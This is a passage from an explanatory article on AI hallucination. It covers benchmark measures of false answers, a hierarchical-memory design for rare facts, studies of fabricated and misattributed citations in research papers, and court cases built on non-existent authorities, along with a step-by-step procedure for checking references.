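Most of that 18 per cent comes from the failed searches. If the model abstained whenever the search failed, it would answer only 4 per cent of questions wrongly. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search fails. Damani and colleagues tested models on questions with missing paragraphs, which resemble failed searches, and the model rewarded only for right answers remained badly overconfident. Retrieval therefore works best in a model whose training also rewarded it for recognising missing evidence.

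### Storing rare facts in separate memory

Apple researchers have tried to improve the model's own memory instead. In an ordinary model, every document changes the same parameters, so text about football can overwrite what the model learned about a rare metal. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) describes a design that gives each topic some parameters of its own.

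1. Software sorts 3.2 billion training documents into 16 broad groups by meaning, then splits each group into 16, and repeats this to give four levels, with 65,536 groups at the lowest.

2. Groups have their own blocks of memory parameters. A small central model, called the anchor, is always active.

3. For each training document, the program fetches the blocks for the groups it belongs to and trains them together with the anchor. A block at the lowest level changes only when the model reads a document on its narrow topic, so other subjects seldom overwrite it.

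4. When a user asks a question, the program uses the wording to choose which blocks to load.

The clearest result concerns the atomic numbers of chemical elements. For the fifth of elements that appeared least often in the corpus, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17 per cent right. It got 83 per cent right with memory blocks, which added about 10 per cent to the parameters in use. Each fifth has only about 24 elements, so the rise is from roughly 4 correct answers to 20.

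Gains on broader tests were smaller. On seven benchmarks that require specific knowledge, memory raised the average score of a 160-million-parameter model from 34.1 to 40.3 per cent, and that of a 410-million-parameter model from 40.9 to 45.9. Having more parameters explains only part of the gain. A 160-million-parameter anchor model with 240 million parameters of fetched memory scored 44.5 per cent, 3.6 points more than an ordinary model of about the same total size.

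The design reduces forgetting, so it should help most with facts that appear in the corpus a few times. It cannot supply facts that the corpus lacks, and it would store a false statement as readily as a true one. A misleadingly worded question could load the wrong blocks. Unlike retrieval, the design gives the user no document to check, though a system can use both. Deleting a block might one day let a developer remove an error or a private record, but Pouransari and colleagues have only preliminary results on this.

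### Current error rates and how to read them

Accuracy counts right answers and treats a false answer the same as an honest "I don't know". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, therefore reports two other figures. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right. Three invented models show how the measures differ:

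| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 60% | 40% | 0% | 20 | 100% | 40% |
| Abstains when unsure | 55% | 10% | 35% | 45 | 22% | 15% |
| Hardly ever answers | 5% | 1% | 94% | 4 | 1% | 17% |

The first model has the highest accuracy, but users who rely on its answers will be misled most often. The third has by far the lowest hallucination rate but is almost useless.

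Real models show the same pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current benchmark with an accuracy of 79 per cent and a net score of 67, which implies that about 12 per cent of its answers are wrong. It therefore gives wrong answers to about 12 of the 21 questions in every hundred that it does not get right, so its hallucination rate must be about 57 per cent. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8 per cent, although a model with 1.7 billion parameters can store far fewer facts than Fable. On the benchmark's earlier version, a model with only a billion parameters had the lowest rate. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first for accuracy and 15th for avoiding hallucination.

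Scores have risen quickly since Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, when the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 43 with an accuracy of 67 per cent, so about 24 per cent of its answers were wrong. Fable 5.2 has halved that share on a new version of the benchmark, which is harder because it leaves out questions that most models had learned to answer.

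Models still make more errors on some kinds of question than on others. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, covers a test in 12 languages built on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model answered 12.1 per cent of the questions wrongly and said it was unsure about 55.2 per cent. If it answered the rest correctly, 27 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong.

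Error rates also depend on whether claims or responses are counted. Aigazine reports that, in OpenAI's tests of the older GPT-5.2, 0.8 per cent of claims were incorrect but 5.8 per cent of responses had at least one major error. A long answer makes many claims, so even a low error rate per claim can leave a mistake in a noticeable share of answers.

A buyer can adjust these figures for how serious a mistake would be. In the benchmark's net score, each wrong answer cancels one right answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. At a target of 0.75, each wrong answer cancels three right ones, and Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. At 0.9, each wrong answer cancels nine, and Fable would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, less than the zero for a model that never answers. Fable might abstain more if the instructions stated the higher penalty, so the buyer should rerun the test with the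 penalty in the prompt.

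## Checking references before relying on them

Language models still produce some false references even with better training and retrieval, so anyone who relies on a reference has to check that the work exists as described and that it supports the claim.

### The procedure

1. Search for the full title in quotation marks. For research papers, use Crossref, PubMed or the publisher's site. For English law, the High Court's judgment in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) lists suitable sources, including the government's legislation database and the National Archives' database of judgments. If the title does not turn up, search for its most unusual words, then see what the journal printed in the stated volume and pages.

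2. Compare the authors, year, journal and volume with the publisher's record. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Andrej Karpathy would pass the first step but fail this one.

3. Follow the DOI or web address and check that it leads to the same title.

4. Open the work and find the passage behind the claim. Check quotations word for word. Make sure that the claim is no broader than the passage, and that the passage gives the work's own finding and not a view it goes on to reject.

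5. Look for a retraction or, in law, a later decision that overruled the case.

6. If the work cannot be found, ask whoever cited it for a copy before calling it fabricated. It may be an old book or a thesis that no database covers.

A working DOI proves only that somebody registered that code for some work, and a model may have attached it to the wrong paper.

A search engine entry doesn't prove that a paper exists either. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but appear in other papers' reference lists. An entry with no abstract, full text or publisher's page may show only that somebody cited the title.

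Few readers have time to check every reference, so they should start with the ones a conclusion depends on. Agreement between several models can help sort a long list, but it does not replace opening the cited work. An editor can run a program over the whole list and check by hand the references it flags, and a court can require a copy of every authority cited.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

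The fourth step takes the longest, and it is the only one that catches misattributed claims. Misattributions occur even when a model has the right documents in its context.

In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) gave two small Llama models up to 15 documents per question and had them write reports with a source after each statement. Of the 3-billion-parameter model's 301 citations, 93 (31 per cent) pointed to a document that did not support the statement, as did 107 of the 8-billion-parameter model's 572 (19 per cent). A larger Llama model judged the citations. Its agreement with human assessors was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the exact rates are uncertain. Current assistants are much larger and probably do better.

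Dassen and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers, which seem to store most facts, contributed more strongly when a citation was right than when it was wrong, perhaps because what the model had memorized matched what it had read. Earlier research blamed wrong citations on models relying too much on memory, but if that were the whole explanation, these layers should be more active when a citation is wrong. Other signals differed between the two models. In the smaller one, the feed-forward and attention layers pushed the model's activity in similar directions at correct citations, but the best detector for the larger one relied on a different pattern. These are correlations, so they do not establish what causes a wrong citation.

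van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, intervened directly to study why a model adds a citation at all. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured how much this changed its preference for starting a citation:

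score = (preference after copying − preference in the receiving run) ÷ (preference in the source run − preference in the receiving run).

A score of 1 means the copied part accounts for the whole difference. The question was identical in both runs, yet copying the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Copying the activity at the answer had less effect. The model seems to cite a document largely because the document mentions the same thing as the question, whether or not the answer came from that document.

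A model can therefore answer from memory and add a citation that happens to be correct. This does little harm to a reader who opens the source and finds the claim there. The greater danger is that the same shortcut could lead a model to cite a page on the right subject that does not contain the claim. The experiment does not test this, because its irrelevant documents were randomly chosen statements, usually on other subjects. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. Until someone runs it, checkers should not accept a source just because its title fits the topic.

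### Fabricated references in 2.5 million papers

Controlled audits measure what models produce, but authors may remove false references before they publish. Zhao and colleagues measured the false references that remain, using 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles.

Their program looked up each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and found 95.1 per cent of them. GPT-4o mini then removed entries that were not academic references, and the team corrected titles that the software had extracted badly. This left 1.54 per cent unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and accepted a title if it had a clear record or if several papers cited it consistently.

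Some real works still had no match, but the share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers counted only the share above that level as fabricated. The method therefore estimates how many references are fabricated but doesn't identify which ones.

| Collection | Papers | References | Estimated fabricated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
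|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central, 10% sample | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The team estimated 146,932 fabricated references in these collections in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to December. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total, and its figure appears to be scaled up from the sample. The SSRN figures are harder to reconcile, because a rate of 1.91 per cent and a count of 767 imply about 40,000 references that month, roughly a tenth of the monthly average if the collection covers the same years as the others. Records for recent SSRN papers may have been incomplete, in which case the true total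 would be higher.

Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound because it counts only titles that do not exist. It leaves out real titles with invented authors, and the Google Scholar rule could accept a fabricated title that several authors had copied.

Most affected papers contain only a few false references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. An editor who looks only for reference lists full of fabrications will miss most of these papers.

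Moderators and journals stopped only a minority of fabricated references. Among 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, the fabrication rate reached 2.2 per cent by August 2025, but an estimated 78.8 per cent of fabricated references were in manuscripts that passed. This is not surprising, since arXiv does not ask its moderators to audit references. The team also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and reports that 85.3 per cent of the fabrications remained. If that figure includes real references that the program failed to match, the share for fabrications alone could be lower, because nobody had a reason to remove a real reference.

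Fabricated references also distort who gets credit. The author names in them were 22.2 per cent less likely than those in real references to match any known researcher. The researchers who matched had 68.8 per cent more publications and 58.3 per cent more citations than those credited in comparable real references. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names, which implies a rise from about 84 to 91 per cent, though the team calls the evidence on gender suggestive. An invented name can match a real person by accident, so some of these researchers may not be the ones whose names the model had learned.

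Real references in the same papers also favoured prominent researchers. This could be another effect of using models, which recall famous work best. But researchers whose papers were affected had published much less than others (62.1 per cent less on arXiv), and newcomers may cite famous work even without using a model. The comparison matched papers by date, field and number of references, but not by the authors' experience.

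### Whether models caused the increase

The excess of unmatched titles is only indirect evidence of model use. The unmatched share could also rise if authors cited more recent work, which databases take time to add, or more literature that databases cover poorly, such as papers in languages other than English. People can also invent references without a model.

Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had higher fabrication rates, with a correlation of 0.44. Differences in estimated AI use therefore account for about a fifth of the variation between fields. Individual papers showed the same association. However, people who use a model to polish their English may also cite more non-English work, which could produce a correlation without any fabrication.

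The timing is stronger evidence. The rise began in 2023 and steepened in mid-2024 in all four collections, which cover different fields and extract references in different ways. A change in citation habits could explain this only if it fit the same dates. The credited names are also evidence of model use, because gaps in a database should mostly produce unmatched works by obscure authors, whereas these references attached well-known researchers to titles that do not exist. Models are known to do this, as GPT-4.1 did with its paper on RFM analysis. Model use is therefore the best explanation for most of the increase, although the exact number depends on the baseline staying constant.

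A direct check would be to sample unmatched references from 2021 and 2025, hide the dates and have librarians search for each work. This would measure how much the share of non-existent works had grown. To show that a model produced a particular reference would still require the author's account or drafting records.

Zhao and colleagues cite a January 2026 study by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, *HalluCitation Matters*, which reports 300 individual papers with hallucinated references at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for language-processing research. The study relied on human evaluation, which is expensive to scale. Identifying specific papers gives better evidence that particular references are false than a statistical excess does, and editors can act on it. But 300 is a count of papers, so it cannot be compared directly with a percentage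 of references, and it comes from a field whose members use language models more than most.

### How far to trust an automatic alarm

Fabricated references are rare in most published work, so even a good checking program will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a program catches 95 per cent of fabricated references and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real ones. At arXiv's rate of 0.39 per cent, 10,000 references include 39 fabricated ones. The program catches about 37 of them and also flags 498 of the 9,961 real references. Only 37 of its 535 alarms, or about 7 per cent, are correct.

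In general,

share of alarms that are right = s × b ÷ [s × b + f × (1 − b)],

where *b* is the share of references that are fabricated, *s* is the share of those that the program catches, and *f* is the share of real references that it wrongly flags. The same program is much more useful where fabrication is common:

| References checked | Fabricated | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| New arXiv papers, August 2025 | 0.39% | 7% |
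| New SSRN papers, August 2025 | 1.91% | 27% |
| A list from a model with a 20% fabrication rate | 20% | 83% |

A simple program for checking references could realistically flag 5 per cent of real ones by mistake. The first search by Zhao and colleagues failed to find 4.9 per cent of titles, mostly because the source was not academic or the software had misread the title. For at least half of the flags on arXiv papers to be right, the program could wrongly flag no more than about 0.37 per cent of real references.

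The arXiv papers in the study average 30 references each. If false alarms are independent, a program that wrongly flags 5 per cent of real references will flag at least one in 79 per cent of papers with no fabrications. An editor who rejected every flagged paper would therefore reject most of these papers.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. One with the same accuracy and independent errors would confirm 35 of the 37 real detections and 25 of the 498 false alarms, so about 59 per cent of the remaining alarms would be right. Two programs that search the same databases will miss the same obscure books, so a person should do the second check by looking for the work itself.

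### False authorities in court

Lawyers usually cite cases as authority for a legal rule, so an invented case can misstate the law. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

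A recent English case shows how long a false citation can go unnoticed. In *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, a boy challenged the Crown Prosecution Service's (CPS) decision to keep prosecuting him for an offence allegedly committed when he was 11. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) gives the dates from the judgment. A senior prosecutor wrote the record of the decision on 21 April 2026 and referred in it three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The CPS disclosed the record on 7 October, and the boy's lawyers then discovered that *R v J* did not exist.

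The prosecutor said she had meant a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal propositions she relied on were not in that decision either. A search for the title would have exposed the wrong citation, but checking whether the real decision contained those propositions required reading it.

In their judgment of 29 October, the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the false citation did not affect the outcome. They said the real question was whether the principles in the record were wrong in law, and they had already rejected the criticisms of those principles (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*).

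The judgment does not mention AI. According to Bot Mutiny, the *Guardian* understands that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, and the CPS said only that the error came from online legal research. In *Ayinde*, the High Court had already compared lawyers' responsibility for checking AI research to their responsibility for information from an internet search.

False citations can also spread from one document to the next. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* reports that, in an earlier extradition case, the CPS's grounds of opposition cited two non-existent authorities, which a junior barrister then repeated in another document. Nobody noticed when the court considered permission to appeal. According to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, the CPS told the judge that generative AI may have been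 the immediate source but that the "operative cause" was the failure to verify.

Current counts differ because they don't all cover the same cases. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. A UK list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee had 101 entries in early November. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), Lee warns that the entries include suspected and disputed incidents, so an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. People representing themselves accounted for 64 per cent of the first 100, and lawyers or law firms for 18 per cent. For England and Wales in 2026 alone, Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) counts at least 25 cases from published judgments, including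 some about AI-written witness statements.

Charlotin's quarterly figures fell from 462 to 435 and then 376 during 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. At that pace, the quarter would end at about 200, though later additions could raise the total. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better models and tools. The figures don't measure what share of all filings contain false citations, and they exclude errors that no court noticed or recorded in a decision.

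Better tools may also leave errors that are harder to detect. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed invented quotation marks from a brief but left the false legal propositions in place. A program that checks only whether cases exist would not catch those propositions.

### The return of false references to training corpora

Because developers train many models on open-access papers, Zhao and colleagues predict a feedback loop in which new models learn the false references that older ones produced. Only some steps of that loop have supporting observations:

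| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Published papers contain more references to non-existent works | Observed, as an excess over the level before 2023 |
| Search engines list such works | Observed in Google Scholar |
| A model repeats a false phrase from published text | Strong indirect evidence for "vegetative electron microscopy" |
| A model repeats a particular fabricated reference because it was in the corpus | Predicted, with little sign of it in the test by Topaz and colleagues |
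| Each generation of models fabricates more references as a result | Predicted |

A model is unlikely to retain a fabricated reference that appears only once in its training data. At 40 tokens each, 146,932 such references would make up about 0.00004 per cent of a 15-trillion-token corpus. A model would need to see each one about 65 times to retain it, according to a rough estimate from the experiment with invented passages about Mars. The main risk therefore comes from fabricated references that many authors copy.

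A model with search could spread a false reference sooner than one without, because it can copy the reference from a paper's reference list without being retrained. A person or the model could prevent this by trying to open the cited work.

*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) quotes a tribunal judge who left the names of suspected fake cases out of a published decision because including them "may perpetuate the loop of such cases being cited by AI". This keeps the names out of one source, but makes it harder for other lawyers to recognise those cases.

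Researchers could test whether a new model has learned fabricated references from its training data by collecting some that were published before its knowledge cutoff and writing equally plausible ones that have never appeared anywhere. They would then give the model the opening of each reference and compare how often it supplied the rest. If it completed the published ones more often, and an older model trained before their publication did not, the new model probably learned them from its training data.
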